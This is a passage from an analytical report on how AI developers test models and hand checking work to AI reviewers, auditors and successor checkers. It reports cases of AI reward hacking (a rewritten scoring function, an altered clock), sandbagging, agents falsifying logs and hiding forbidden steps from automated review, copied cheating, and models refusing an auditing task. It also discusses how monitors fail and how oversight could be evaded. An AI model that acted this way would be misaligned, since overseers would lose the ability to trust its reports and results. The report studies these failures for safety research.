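A late review can also draw on evidence that didn't exist at release. METR reviewed the February report's section on automated research and found the argument inadequate, partly because Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and had counted a missing answer as a "no". On that evidence alone, METR would probably have rejected the conclusion that the risk was very low. It accepted the conclusion because of evidence from after the release of Claude Opus 4.6, including METR's own tests and the lack of reports that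 the model had automated any key field of research. Releasing a model first and gathering such evidence later would be reckless if the model could do serious harm in its first weeks.

### How much time developers allow

Developers disclose little about how long they test their models. One of the few figures for testing before internal use is the 24-hour check that Anthropic ran on Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on reviewing models before internal use, so the company has kept some form of this step.

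The clearest figure for a public release is the 10 business days that METR (2026) had access to Claude Opus 5.5, which it tested on five tasks. METR called the evaluation preliminary and examined whether the model would dramatically speed up Anthropic's research and whether AI had already done so during the model's development. METR did not assess the model's alignment or check whether Anthropic was following its own policy.

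METR needs roughly ten business days, or about two weeks, for one round of its standard test if little goes wrong. *Both Columns, One Vendor* (Maier, 2026) gives the release dates of four Claude Opus models in 2026, which came 42, 57 and 60 days apart. Two weeks is nearly a quarter of the last gap, and would be nearly half of a 30-day gap. However, the gaps between public releases are weak evidence of how quickly Anthropic's internal generations follow each other. The outside testing may also have run alongside Anthropic's own without causing any delay.

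Many models get no such evaluation. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists nine reports on model evaluations from 2025 but only two from 2026, on GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5.5. METR did other work in 2026, including two broader risk assessments, and it published time horizons for some models without a full report. METR has limited capacity and doesn't promise to cover every important model.

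Righetti wrote that companies typically have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model's training and the planned release. A test that takes longer has to start earlier or happen after the release. If the developer fixes the time available and evaluators fit in what they can, moving faster makes the evaluation less thorough instead of increasing its share of the cycle. Overloaded code reviewers similarly keep up by skimming.

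Less conclusive tests also make the final decision harder. Companies used to be able to rule out a danger quickly if a model scored low on a benchmark. Righetti notes that models now beat experts on most of the biology benchmarks used for this, so someone has to judge how much a high score matters in practice.

A developer can save time by comparing a new model with one it has already assessed. Anthropic treated Opus 5.5 as able to help with known chemical and biological weapons but not with new ones. It reasoned in part that the model differed only modestly from Claude Mythos 5.1 and still had several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below the higher level. This approach works well for a small update, but after ten modest updates, a model may have little in common with the last one that anyone tested in depth.

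## AI systems as reviewers and how reliable they are

How much time delegated checking saves depends on how much of the decision the developer hands over.

### Three degrees of delegation

In the most cautious arrangement, an AI system sorts the work and people still decide every case. Anthropic's commercial code reviewer works this way. According to Anthropic's *Code Review*, several specialized agents examine each change in the context of the whole codebase and post comments ranked by severity, but the comments neither approve nor block the change.

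A developer saves more time if the AI approves the cases that look fine and passes the doubtful ones to a person. OpenAI's Auto-review does this for commands that a coding agent proposes. OpenAI warns that Auto-review does not guarantee security, because testers found ways to mislead it into approving commands without asking the user.

The AI can also decide alone. Meta has a system, described in *RADAR*, that clears low-risk code changes such as typo fixes.

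Suppose a team has 1,000 changes to check, and a person needs ten minutes for each:

| What the AI does | What people still do | Human time |
|---|---|---|
| Sorts the changes and comments on them | Decide on every change | About 167 hours, or less if the comments speed up reading |
| Clears most changes and passes on 5% | Decide on 50 changes | About 8 hours |
| Decides on every change | Maintain the system and perhaps check a sample | None per change |

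If an AI system sends only the doubtful cases to human reviewers, people are already trusting it to check all the others, since nobody looks at what it clears. Even 8 hours of human review can delay a training run if one of the 50 remaining changes is on the critical path.

### What automated code review catches

Anthropic tested its automated reviewer on the company's past mistakes and estimated that having Claude review every change would have stopped about a third of the bugs that caused incidents on claude.ai. Anthropic says the engineers who wrote this code are among the best in the world at building such systems.

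The result is good evidence for adding an AI reviewer to the existing process, but it doesn't show that AI could replace the human reviewers. The test covered only bugs that had got past Anthropic's earlier checks. An AI working alone would also have to catch the bugs that people had caught, which the test left out. Suppose engineers write 90 bugs, and human reviewers catch 60 and miss 30. An AI that catches a third of the missed bugs reduces the number that reach users from 30 to 20. If the AI replaced the human reviewers, it would also have to catch at least 50 of the other 60, or more than 30 bugs would reach users.

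The figure also doesn't measure how well the reviewer would do on research code, where a bug may spoil an experiment without causing any visible incident. It covers ordinary mistakes, whereas an AI system that wanted to sabotage a training run would presumably try to hide the harmful change.

A catch rate also leaves out the problems that wrong or useless comments cause. A reader of the Linux news site LWN (2026) made this point about Sashiko, another AI code reviewer. If a tool catches half of all bugs but its other comments lead developers to introduce twice as many new ones, the code gets worse.

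Anthropic's engineers marked fewer than 1% of the AI review tool's findings as incorrect, according to InfoQ (2026), although some may have ignored incorrect findings without marking them. The tool takes about 20 minutes on average to review a change. It found issues in 84% of changes longer than 1,000 lines, with an average of 7.5 for the author to deal with, and in 31% of changes shorter than 50 lines.

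OpenAI uses a similar reviewer on every internal code change. Its engineers changed their code in response to 52.7% of the comments, according to ZenML's *Deploying Agentic Code Review at Scale with GPT-5 Codex* (2025). Some of the other comments may have been correct but too minor to act on.

OpenAI had to balance recall, the share of real problems that a reviewer reports, and precision, the share of its reports that are real problems, when designing the tool. Trębacz (2025) explained in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* that asking GPT-5 for every possible issue raises recall but lowers precision, while asking only for serious bugs does the opposite. OpenAI found that letting its reviewer search the whole codebase and run code improved both measures.

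OpenAI favored precision because developers stop trusting a tool that raises too many false alarms. This makes sense for a tool that assists people, but if nobody else will look at the code, the tool also needs high recall.

### AI auditors on records of misbehavior

Reviewing an agent's behavior differs from reviewing its code. An auditor reads a transcript, the record of what the agent did and sometimes of its reasoning, and estimates how likely it is that the agent misbehaved. METR built *MALT* (2025) to test such auditors on transcripts with known answers. It contains 10,919 transcripts from 21 models working on software and research tasks, of which people reviewed 2,690 by hand.

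Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, used this data to test GPT-5, GPT-5 nano, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash as auditors. They looked at two kinds of misbehavior:

- **Reward hacking**, which here means cheating on a task, for example by ignoring its rules or tampering with the scoring.
- **Sandbagging**, which means deliberately performing below one's ability, for example to hide a dangerous skill.

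The best auditors caught nearly all the reward hacking and around 80% of the sandbagging while flagging 5% of innocent transcripts. Two newer models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, refused to do the task. Hall and Thompson suspected that a different prompt would have avoided the refusals, but they wanted to stay close to METR's original test.

In METR's test a year earlier, the best auditors caught 87% of the reward hacking and 78% of the sandbagging at the same false-alarm rate. The improvement on reward hacking may not come from better models, since METR's best auditor overall was GPT-5, and OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms* also attributes a 98% catch rate in the new test to GPT-5. The collection has only 103 natural examples of reward hacking, so a few transcripts can change the result noticeably.

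OpenAI's o3 was asked to build a system that solved a programming problem, but it changed the scoring function so that every answer passed. All the auditors in Hall and Thompson's test caught this. In METR's test, an agent that was asked to speed up a piece of code altered the clock so that the code appeared to run 1,000 times faster. The auditor, o4-mini, gave the transcript a suspicion score of zero and praised the agent's valid optimizations.

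The sandbagging result is less reassuring than it looks, because most of the examples were artificial. METR told Claude 3.7 Sonnet to underperform, then used another model to remove any mention of that instruction from Claude's reasoning. METR found no severe examples that occurred naturally. It warned that real sandbagging could look just like the work of a weaker model, and that developers should probably not rely on transcripts to catch it.

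A separate experiment, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), supports that warning. One team trained five models, some of which underperformed under certain conditions. A second team questioned the models, examined their internal workings and trained them further, but could not reliably tell which ones were sandbagging.

METR's auditors also caught less sandbagging when they couldn't see the agent's reasoning. That could become a bigger problem. The UK's AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

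### Why rare misbehavior produces so many false alarms

Even a 5% false-alarm rate creates a lot of work when misbehavior is rare. Suppose AI agents take 100,000 actions, of which 100 are bad, and an auditor catches 80% of the bad ones and wrongly flags 5% of the other 99,900. It catches 80 bad actions, misses 20, and raises 4,995 false alarms.

People then have 5,075 alarms to examine. At ten minutes each, that is about 846 hours, or 21 weeks of full-time work for one person. Checking all 100,000 actions by hand would take almost 17,000 hours, so the auditor cuts review time by about 95%. But only one alarm in 63 is real, which makes approval fatigue likely. If only ten of the 100,000 actions were bad, about one alarm in 625 would be real.

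A developer can reduce alarms by making the auditor flag only the most suspicious cases, or by having a second AI auditor re-examine each flagged case. The table is based on the assumptions that the stricter setting lowers the false-alarm rate to 0.5% and the catch rate to 50%, and that the second auditor is as good as the first and makes mistakes independently of it.

| Setup | Bad actions caught | Bad actions missed | False alarms | Human time |
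|---|---|---|---|---|
| One auditor | 80 | 20 | 4,995 | 846 hours |
| One auditor with a stricter threshold | 50 | 50 | 500 | 92 hours |
| Two auditors, both must flag the action | 64 | 36 | 250 | 52 hours |
| Two auditors, either can flag the action | 96 | 4 | 9,740 | 1,639 hours |

Requiring both auditors to agree saves 94% of the remaining human time, but 16 more bad actions get through. Whether that is acceptable depends on what those actions could do. A developer might accept it for small coding shortcuts but not for attempts to steal a model's weights.

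A second auditor also helps less if it makes the same mistakes as the first. If it repeated half of the first auditor's false alarms instead of 5%, people would still need about 427 hours. It therefore matters a great deal whether AI checkers share flaws with each other and with the systems they check.

The stricter threshold also has a practical problem. METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) describes setting a threshold by running the auditor on transcripts known to be innocent and choosing the score that only 5% of them exceed. A much lower false-positive rate requires an auditor whose scores distinguish slightly suspicious transcripts from very suspicious ones, but METR found that auditors rarely gave scores between the two ends of the scale on the MALT transcripts. The chosen rate may also not hold for agents doing other kinds of work.

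OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists several stages for monitoring the company's own agents: probes that read a model's internal activity, then an AI reviewer, an investigative agent, a further automated investigation and a human response. Such a system can reserve its most resource-intensive checks for the few cases that reach the later stages, but those stages can't catch anything the first one misses.

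People outside a company can't easily tell how well its AI monitoring works. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) notes that AI monitors are now the main oversight of agents that developers use internally. It proposes that independent evaluators work inside the company and test whether the monitors cover all internal uses, would detect an agent running without authorization, and can themselves be trusted.

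Hall and Thompson concluded that the auditors they tested don't suit settings where catching nearly every bad action is very important, but are extremely useful for estimating how common misbehavior is. To estimate this, a developer subtracts the expected false alarms from the total number of alarms and adjusts for the cases the auditor misses. This works well for common misbehavior. If 10,000 of the 100,000 actions were bad and the true false-alarm rate were 5.1% instead of the expected 5%, the estimate would be about 10,120. With only 100 bad actions, the same small error would raise the estimate to 233. For rare misbehavior, the developer would need people to check at least a sample of the alarms.

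Human reviewers' work also grows with the number of actions agents take. If that number doubles each generation, the false-alarm rate must fall by about half each generation to keep reviewers' hours constant.

### METR's investigation with AI analysts

In August 2026, METR had to review far more material than its staff could read. The previous month, agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI let two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research investigate on its premises for a total of six days.

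The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, often many millions of tokens long, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. If each transcript had only one million tokens, or roughly 750,000 words, a person would need about 50 hours to read one and 65,000 hours to read them all. The investigators instead used agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which often managed large teams of other agents. The investigators used roughly $400,000 worth of free model access, and OpenAI raised their limit from 40 million tokens per minute to 400 million.

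For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), AI analysts were supposed to find patterns and pick out a small number of passages for people to inspect. But they wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, much of it hard to follow, and often failed to highlight the most important findings. Checking a passage also required reading a lot of the surrounding material. As a result, the investigators had to defer to the AI analysts to a substantial extent. When there is too much to check, people who planned to use AI only to sort material can end up accepting its conclusions.

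The investigators caught several errors by their AI analysts, some of them late. One analyst left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The analysts also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying. One failed to make clear that an agent had acted maliciously and deceptively. The investigators asked a second analyst to look again, and it made the assessment worse by suggesting that the first might have overstated the problem, partly because other agents had approved the action.

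METR could not rule out that its AI analysts had deliberately deceived it. GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the models involved in the incident, and METR was not confident that it would have noticed if the model had lied. More than 7% of the transcripts also contained entries that the agents had falsified, though all the cases METR found were small and obvious.

METR thought a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the AI analysts' errors, but that the investigation would have been completely infeasible in the available time without the analysts. Semafor treated the investigation as a real-world test of the idea that people can use AI to defend themselves against rogue AI, and judged that the idea fell short. That is too harsh a verdict on AI reviewers. The analysts gave METR a useful account of the incident within weeks, though a developer deciding whether a model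 is safe to use would need more certainty than the account provided.

### Where a program can check the answer

Delegation is much safer when a simple program can tell whether the work is correct. A proof assistant such as Lean checks a mathematical proof written in a formal language and rejects it if any step doesn't follow from earlier ones, whether the AI that wrote it was careless or dishonest. A person still has to confirm that the formal statement of the theorem matches what was intended, but that statement may fit on a page even if the proof runs to thousands of pages.

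The same method works for some software. If an AI rewrites a program to make it faster, it can also supply a proof that the new version always gives the same output as the old one. The reviewer can then read the claim instead of the code. Formal proofs could also help with safeguards, for example by showing that a program never gives an agent access to certain files. But a proof covers only what its formal statement describes, so the agent might still reach the files through a different program.

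Ordinary tests are easier to write but prove less, since they cover only the cases someone thought to include. They work best when the goal is narrow. When Anthropic measures how much a new model can speed up training code, it fixes the goal and the correctness checks in advance, so nobody has to judge each attempt. But a test is useful only if the AI can't tamper with it. The agent that changed the scoring function and the one that changed the clock both scored well without doing the work. Developers can make tampering harder by scoring the work on a separate machine that the agent can't reach.

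Much of the judgment in research has no such test. Anthropic's examples are choosing which problems matter, deciding which results to trust and recognizing when an approach is a dead end. To find out whether a team chose the better of two research directions, a developer would have to pursue both, which could take months and a lot of computing power. Even then, the better idea might fail because of a bug or bad luck.

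One substitute for human review is an AI judge. In Anthropic's comparison of researchers' and models' next steps, the Claude judge had hindsight. Hindsight helps with a detour of a few hours, but it isn't available to someone who must decide today whether to start a training run that will take months.

Anthropic also uses a Claude judge to decide whether coding sessions succeed. A session counts as a success if Claude clearly completed the task without needing correction. By this measure, Claude's success rate on the most open-ended tasks reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. If the user and the judge both overlook a mistake, the session still counts as a success, and mistakes are hardest to see in open-ended tasks.

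A developer can reduce the judgment a decision requires by splitting it into parts. Before a new model goes into use, programs can confirm that its experiments give the same results when repeated, that its code passes tests and that its permissions are set correctly. Someone must still judge whether the model is likely to act against its developer, and nobody knows how to write that question as a formal statement that a program could check.

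## What would justify relying on AI checkers across generations

A developer that asks an AI system whether a new model is safe needs a reason to trust the answer. If model 1 checks model 2, and model 2 then checks model 3, the verdict on model 3 depends on the verdict on model 2. Model 21's verdicts depend on 20 handovers of the checking role, each of which had to produce a checker competent and honest enough for the developer to act on what it reported.

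### How the risk adds up

Suppose a sound checker has a 99% chance of passing the job to another sound one, and an unsound checker never has a sound successor. The chance that the checker is still sound is then 82% (0.99²⁰) after 20 handovers and just under 50% after 69. Keeping it at 99% after 20 handovers would require at most about one failure in 2,000 handovers. At one generation every ten days, the pace at which the earlier example settles, 20 handovers take less than seven months.

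The result depends heavily on what happens after an error:

| What happens to errors | Checker sound after 20 handovers | After 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Successors inherit every error | 82% | 37% |
| Each handover has a 20% chance of repairing an unsound checker | 95% | 95% |
| Each handover has a 50% chance of repairing one | 98% | 98% |
| Successors inherit every error, and the 1% risk of a new one grows by 0.1 points per handover | 67% | 0.2% |

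Over a long series, the ability to repair errors matters more than a low error rate. Without repair, halving the risk of an error at each handover to 0.5% gives a 90% chance of no errors after 20 handovers, but only a 61% chance after 100.

However, repair doesn't undo what an unsound checker did while it was in use. With a 20% chance of repair at each handover, replacing an unsound checker takes five handovers on average, and the developer may start using several flawed models in that time. Repair also leaves the chance that all 20 handovers went well at 82%.

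The multiplication also treats each handover as a separate risk. If the 1% instead represents doubt about whether the whole method works, 20 handovers may be only slightly riskier than one. But a method could work until models reach a certain level of ability and then fail every time.

### A checker that helps to correct its successors

The hopeful view is that a good enough checker will repair errors instead of passing them on. In *Corrigibility*, Christiano (2017) calls an AI system corrigible if it helps people check whether they built the right AI, correct their mistakes, stay informed and remain in control.

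Christiano argues that an agent generally prefers to build successors that share its own preferences, so any flaw in those preferences persists or gets worse. A corrigible agent instead prefers successors that share its overseer's preferences. Even if it understands the overseer's preferences imperfectly, it knows that the overseer would want the next system to understand them better. The first system therefore only has to be close enough to right. Christiano compares the series of systems to someone walking along the bottom of a ravine, where a small misstep leads back to the path, rather than along a balance beam.

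This would put a lineage in the second or third row of the table, at least for small errors. Christiano concedes that some changes that look small could take a system out of the ravine, and that a system that learned corrigibility in training could fail in unfamiliar situations. His argument also doesn't cover a system that accepts correction only because it shares its overseer's long-term goals, because a slight difference in goals would make the two adversaries.

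Christiano also answers an objection from the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky worried that an AI could seem corrigible while it is less capable than people, then behave in extreme ways once it is more intelligent and reconsiders the same principle. Christiano expects corrigibility to shape how the system reasons, rather than to be a principle it explicitly considers.

Even if Christiano is right, a developer has to find out whether its first checker is corrigible. A model whose goal is only to appear corrigible would give the same answers as a corrigible one in most tests.

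### Using AI to make checkers trustworthy

AI systems could also do the research that tells developers when to trust a checker. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), Carlsmith considers it very important to automate alignment research, the work of making AI systems behave as people intend. He thinks this has a real chance of success, though it could fail in many ways. He would start with experimental work, where results are easier to judge, and use that progress to help with the conceptual problems.

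The plan is older than his essay. *The Checklist* (2024), by the head of a safety research group at Anthropic, describes a period in which AI systems do much of the remaining safety work. The plan tolerates some misalignment then, partly because developers wouldn't yet trust AI systems with the highest-stakes decisions. Approving a checker's successor is arguably one of those decisions, so the plan doesn't justify leaving it to the checker.

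*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, describes Anthropic's April 2026 experiment on a problem much like a handover, in which a strong model had to learn from a weaker one. Two researchers tuned four published methods and closed 23% of a performance gap. Nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents, each starting from a different research direction, then spent five days inventing and testing their own methods while sharing findings and code, and closed 97% of the gap.

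The trained models were small by current standards, with about 0.5 billion and 4 billion parameters, and the main task was to pick the better of two chat answers. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the agents' best method closed 94% of the gap on math and 47% on coding. Their second-best method closed 75% on math but made coding results worse. One of the top methods was also tested on the production model Claude Sonnet 4, where the gain was too small to distinguish from noise.

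The agents also cheated in ways the researchers hadn't predicted. One noticed that the most common answer to a math problem was usually correct, so it ignored the weak teacher. Agents also learned some correct answers by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score rose. Anthropic disqualified the entries it caught and concluded that people still need to inspect the results and the methods. Wen and colleagues expect the bottleneck in alignment research to move from having ideas to designing evaluations that agents can't exploit. If so, automation would speed up the research but leave it dependent on a slow human task.

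In August, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) followed with a larger study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, in which Claude Opus 4.8 agents developed training methods against ten problems, including deception and sycophancy. The winning methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap to a perfect score on the tests the agents were optimizing. They also improved results on tests the agents never saw, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. On average, the agents needed six hours to beat the best ideas from 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each but could not revise their ideas after seeing results.

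In another trial, Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of Opus 4.8 on about 2,400 examples, which brought its scores on the same ten problems close to the released version's. Of everything in the study, this trial comes closest to one production model helping to repair another.

A separate copy of Opus 4.8 had to approve the agents' code before each run. Monitoring found cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 records of the agents' work, and some agents hid a forbidden step to get past the automated review. The 2.4% excludes any cheating that the monitoring missed.

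Both experiments used problems with a numerical score. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that much of alignment research has no clear criteria for success and that people's judgment of it is systematically flawed. AIs doing this research could then produce a convincing but badly wrong safety assessment without intending sabotage. A developer can't safely give a model the chance to cause a disaster and watch what it does, so researchers have to measure substitutes such as honesty. A comment on *Can we safely automate alignment research* adds that a company can recover from a failed attempt to make a model more capable, but perhaps not from a failure of alignment.

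Automated research can therefore produce better training methods and tests, but a developer can't yet rely on it to determine whether the tests measure the right thing.

### Shared blind spots

The earlier example assumed that the two auditors made independent mistakes, so although each missed 20% of bad actions, together they missed only 4%. If the second auditor instead missed half of the bad actions that the first missed, 10% would get through. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) warns that two models from the same family may together miss almost as many faults as either one alone. This concern usually applies when a model checks its successor, since both come from the same developer and probably learned from much of the same data.

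*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often 71 models made the same mistakes on a set of more than 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

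Kim and colleagues then used some models to grade others. The graders overrated weaker models, especially related ones, because they accepted wrong answers that matched their own. They underrated stronger models because they rejected correct answers to questions they would have gotten wrong. A checker weaker than the model it checks could therefore miss the faults they share and flag good work as faulty.

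Two other studies support this. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), forecasting errors by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 typically for human forecasters. All of this evidence comes from multiple-choice tests and forecasts, so the overlap could be smaller or larger when models look for faults in research.

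One experiment found some benefit from mixing models. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code and documents produced by a Claude model. Two reviews by the same Claude model found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by Claude and one by a model from another developer found 56.7%, still missing more than 40%. But the mixed pair didn't do significantly better than two reviews by OpenAI's GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one. A cheaper outside model scored no higher than Claude reviewing its own work.

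### Learning to please the checker

If a checker flags a model's behavior, the developer may retrain the model until the checker stops flagging it. The model could learn to behave better or only to produce behavior that the checker passes, and the two look the same as long as the checker judges correctly.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for distinguishing a model that cares about what its developer wants from one that cares about what its grader, the automated process that scores its work, rewards. The researchers trained two copies of a model on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Both then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish a coding task.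 If a model cares only about what its developer wants, it should break the promise less often when it believes the leadership prefers honesty, whatever the grader rewards.

Højmark and colleagues ran this test on two versions of OpenAI's o3, taken from different points in the same training run:

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
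|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The later version followed the grader much more closely, even when its written reasoning acknowledged the conflict. Across 14 tests of coding style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks, models also tended to side with the grader more as training went on. In a separate experiment, training an open model to cheat on tests raised its average shift toward the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points.

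The figures show how ordinary training for better performance can teach a model to follow its grader. This would weaken the self-correction argument, because a model that is good at satisfying its checker looks corrigible whether or not it is. However, the o3 versions had received no safety training, and the strength of the trend varied between tests, so the figures don't describe the models that developers release.

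A developer can protect a checker by keeping its verdicts out of training. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) cites earlier work in which models under strong pressure learned to hide their intent to cheat after researchers made a monitor's verdict part of the reward. But keeping the verdicts out of training helps less if the developer changes and retests a model until the checker approves it, because repeated attempts favor faults the checker can't detect.

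### How cheating spreads between agents

AI checkers and researchers may also influence each other while they work. Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, most using OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. Each agent had to solve a programming problem in which one test expected a wrong answer. An agent could pass only by cheating in a way the instructions forbade, such as writing code that returned the wrong answer for that test. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed the test, or report the fault.

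Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams that shared a record of earlier submissions, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. In another experiment, a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance lowered the rate from 96% to 68%, so the label was a cause of the cheating but not the only one. Vaid suggests that agents learn from the record both that cheating is allowed and how to do it.

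Vaid also tested an AI reviewer that used the same model as the agents. It approved only one of 172 cheats, so sharing a model did not stop it from recognizing an obvious violation. But a checker that is right about almost every case can still fail to stop a bad method from spreading. Nearly all the cheats were labeled as rejected, yet 34% of the agents that then saw the cheat in the record cheated themselves.

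In networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbor cheated, versus 2% of the others. Warnings from honest agents helped most if they came before a cheat was accepted. After a warning, 20% of agents copied an unlabeled cheat, compared with 82% for an accepted one.

The evidence that cheating passes to later agents is much weaker. Within one conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem, compared with 32% of those whose first problem came with an empty record. When a fresh agent received only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. Vaid did not test whether an accepted cheat in training data would affect the next generation of models.

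Susceptibility also depends on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Developers may therefore be able to train models to resist this kind of influence, though every experiment used the same kind of programming problem.

### Checking a stronger model

A developer could avoid a long chain of handovers by using one trusted model to check every later one. But the gap in ability between the checker and the newest model would keep growing.

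Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured the effect of such gaps in four games between an overseer and a model trying to defeat it. They rated both sides on the Elo scale from chess, on which a player with a 400-point advantage should win ten games out of 11. They then estimated how often oversight would succeed against a model whose general ability was 400 points above the first overseer's:

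| Game | What the overseer must do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two AI debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the hidden culprit in a group | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a fault hidden on purpose in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping a fictional company | 9.4% |

The debate figure is hardly better than guessing, since one of the two debaters must be right. Success generally fell further as the gap widened. These early results, from April 2025, come from simplified games with models such as GPT-4o, so the percentages are weak evidence about current checkers.

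The more lasting contribution is a way to compare one big handover with several small ones. Suppose a checker succeeds 99% of the time against a model of equal ability, the final model is 800 points stronger, and each point of ability helps both sides equally. The Elo formula then gives:

| Number of handovers | Gap at each | Success at each | All succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 points | 50% | 50% |
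| 2 | 400 points | 91% | 83% |
| 4 | 200 points | 97% | 88% |
| 8 | 100 points | 98% | 87% |

Small steps help because each checker is closer in ability to the model it checks, but beyond a certain number, extra handovers add more risk than they remove. If the checker succeeds only half the time against a model of equal ability, a single handover is best, but even that succeeds only about 1% of the time. A long chain is therefore useful only when checking is easier than deceiving the checker. Engels and colleagues also assume that the outcome of one step doesn't affect the next, but acknowledge that in reality errors could compound or shrink from step to step.

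Later work has looked for ways to give the checker this kind of advantage. *FormalJudge* (2026) tested open models of four sizes as agents and judges. Ordinary AI judges became less accurate as the agents got larger. Accuracy held up better when the judge only extracted simple facts and a program did the logical reasoning. With this method, even the smallest judge detected deception by the largest agent far better than the best ordinary judge did. The method still requires the right facts and a rule that a program can apply.

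*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) is more optimistic about debate. In its setup, the judge sees a stronger model's answer and a critic's argument about it, so the judge doesn't have to find the flaws alone. But according to Bodkin and colleagues, there is no documented case of a leading AI company using such oversight methods in production.

### Four grounds for trust

A developer can use four main kinds of evidence that a checker is sound. They differ in how much new human work they require for each generation.

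| Evidence | Main weakness | Human time in each generation |
|---|---|---|
| Track record | A new checker has none of its own | Yes, to find out which verdicts were right |
| Tests with planted faults | They cover only faults that someone thought of | Some, to design new faults and confirm the answers |
| Independent models | They may share mistakes | Little, if the developer already trusts them |
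| Human spot checks | People may misjudge difficult work | Yes |

A track record can support trust in a checker's everyday verdicts. If a developer checks 300 of them and finds no mistakes, it can be 95% confident that the error rate on similar cases is below 1%. Handovers are much rarer. Twenty without a failure would rule out only failure rates above about 14% with the same confidence, so no developer could establish the 99% in the opening example from handovers alone. A record from easier work is also weak evidence about harder work, and a model that behaves well only to gain its checker's approval will have an excellent record until approval no longer serves its goals.

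Developers can avoid the wait by testing a checker on planted faults, because they know the right answers in advance. AI systems can run the tests and suggest new faults. But old faults become too easy or leak into training data, and someone has to confirm that the new ones resemble the dangers that matter. If the previous checker confirms this, the test depends on the same chain of trust it is supposed to support.

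Using independent models as checkers takes the least human time, because a model from another developer, or an older one that people have studied closely, can check each new generation automatically. However, the studies of shared errors suggest that coming from a different developer is weak evidence of independence. An older model also falls further behind with each generation. When a newer version replaces the outside model, the developer has to establish trust in that version too.

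Of the four, only human spot checks don't ultimately rely on an AI system's judgment. As with comprehension audits, a random sample needn't grow with the amount of work, but each case may take longer to check as the work gets harder. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) criticizes a safety argument that assumed people would oversee AI systems at least as well as they oversee employees. The reviewers found no demonstration of this and listed fatigue and time pressure among the risks. The UK AI Security Institute found in December 2026 that AI systems are becoming harder to monitor, which adds to the difficulty of checking them.

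Human checks can still shorten the chain of handovers. If people could establish every fifth generation whether the checker is sound, and replace it if it isn't, no verdict would depend on more than five unexamined handovers. If each handover has a 99% chance of going well, the chance that all five do is about 95%, however many generations came before. The developer would have to set aside human time for this review every five generations.

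## Whether delegated checking keeps the cost of care proportional

A ten-day human review every five generations adds an average of two days per generation, and that average doesn't fall as the rest of the loop speeds up. Checks also use computing power and human labor, and the calendar time, computing power and labor they require each grow differently as research accelerates.

A developer may also accept a less efficient method because it is easier to check. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, give the example of avoiding "neuralese", in which a model reasons in internal numbers instead of readable text. The research itself then takes more resources, which a count of review hours wouldn't include.

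### Time, compute and labor

Calendar time stays proportional if the checks on the critical path get shorter at the same rate as the machine work. Computational checks can speed up this way, but a laboratory trial is limited by the time cells need to grow, even if AI runs it.

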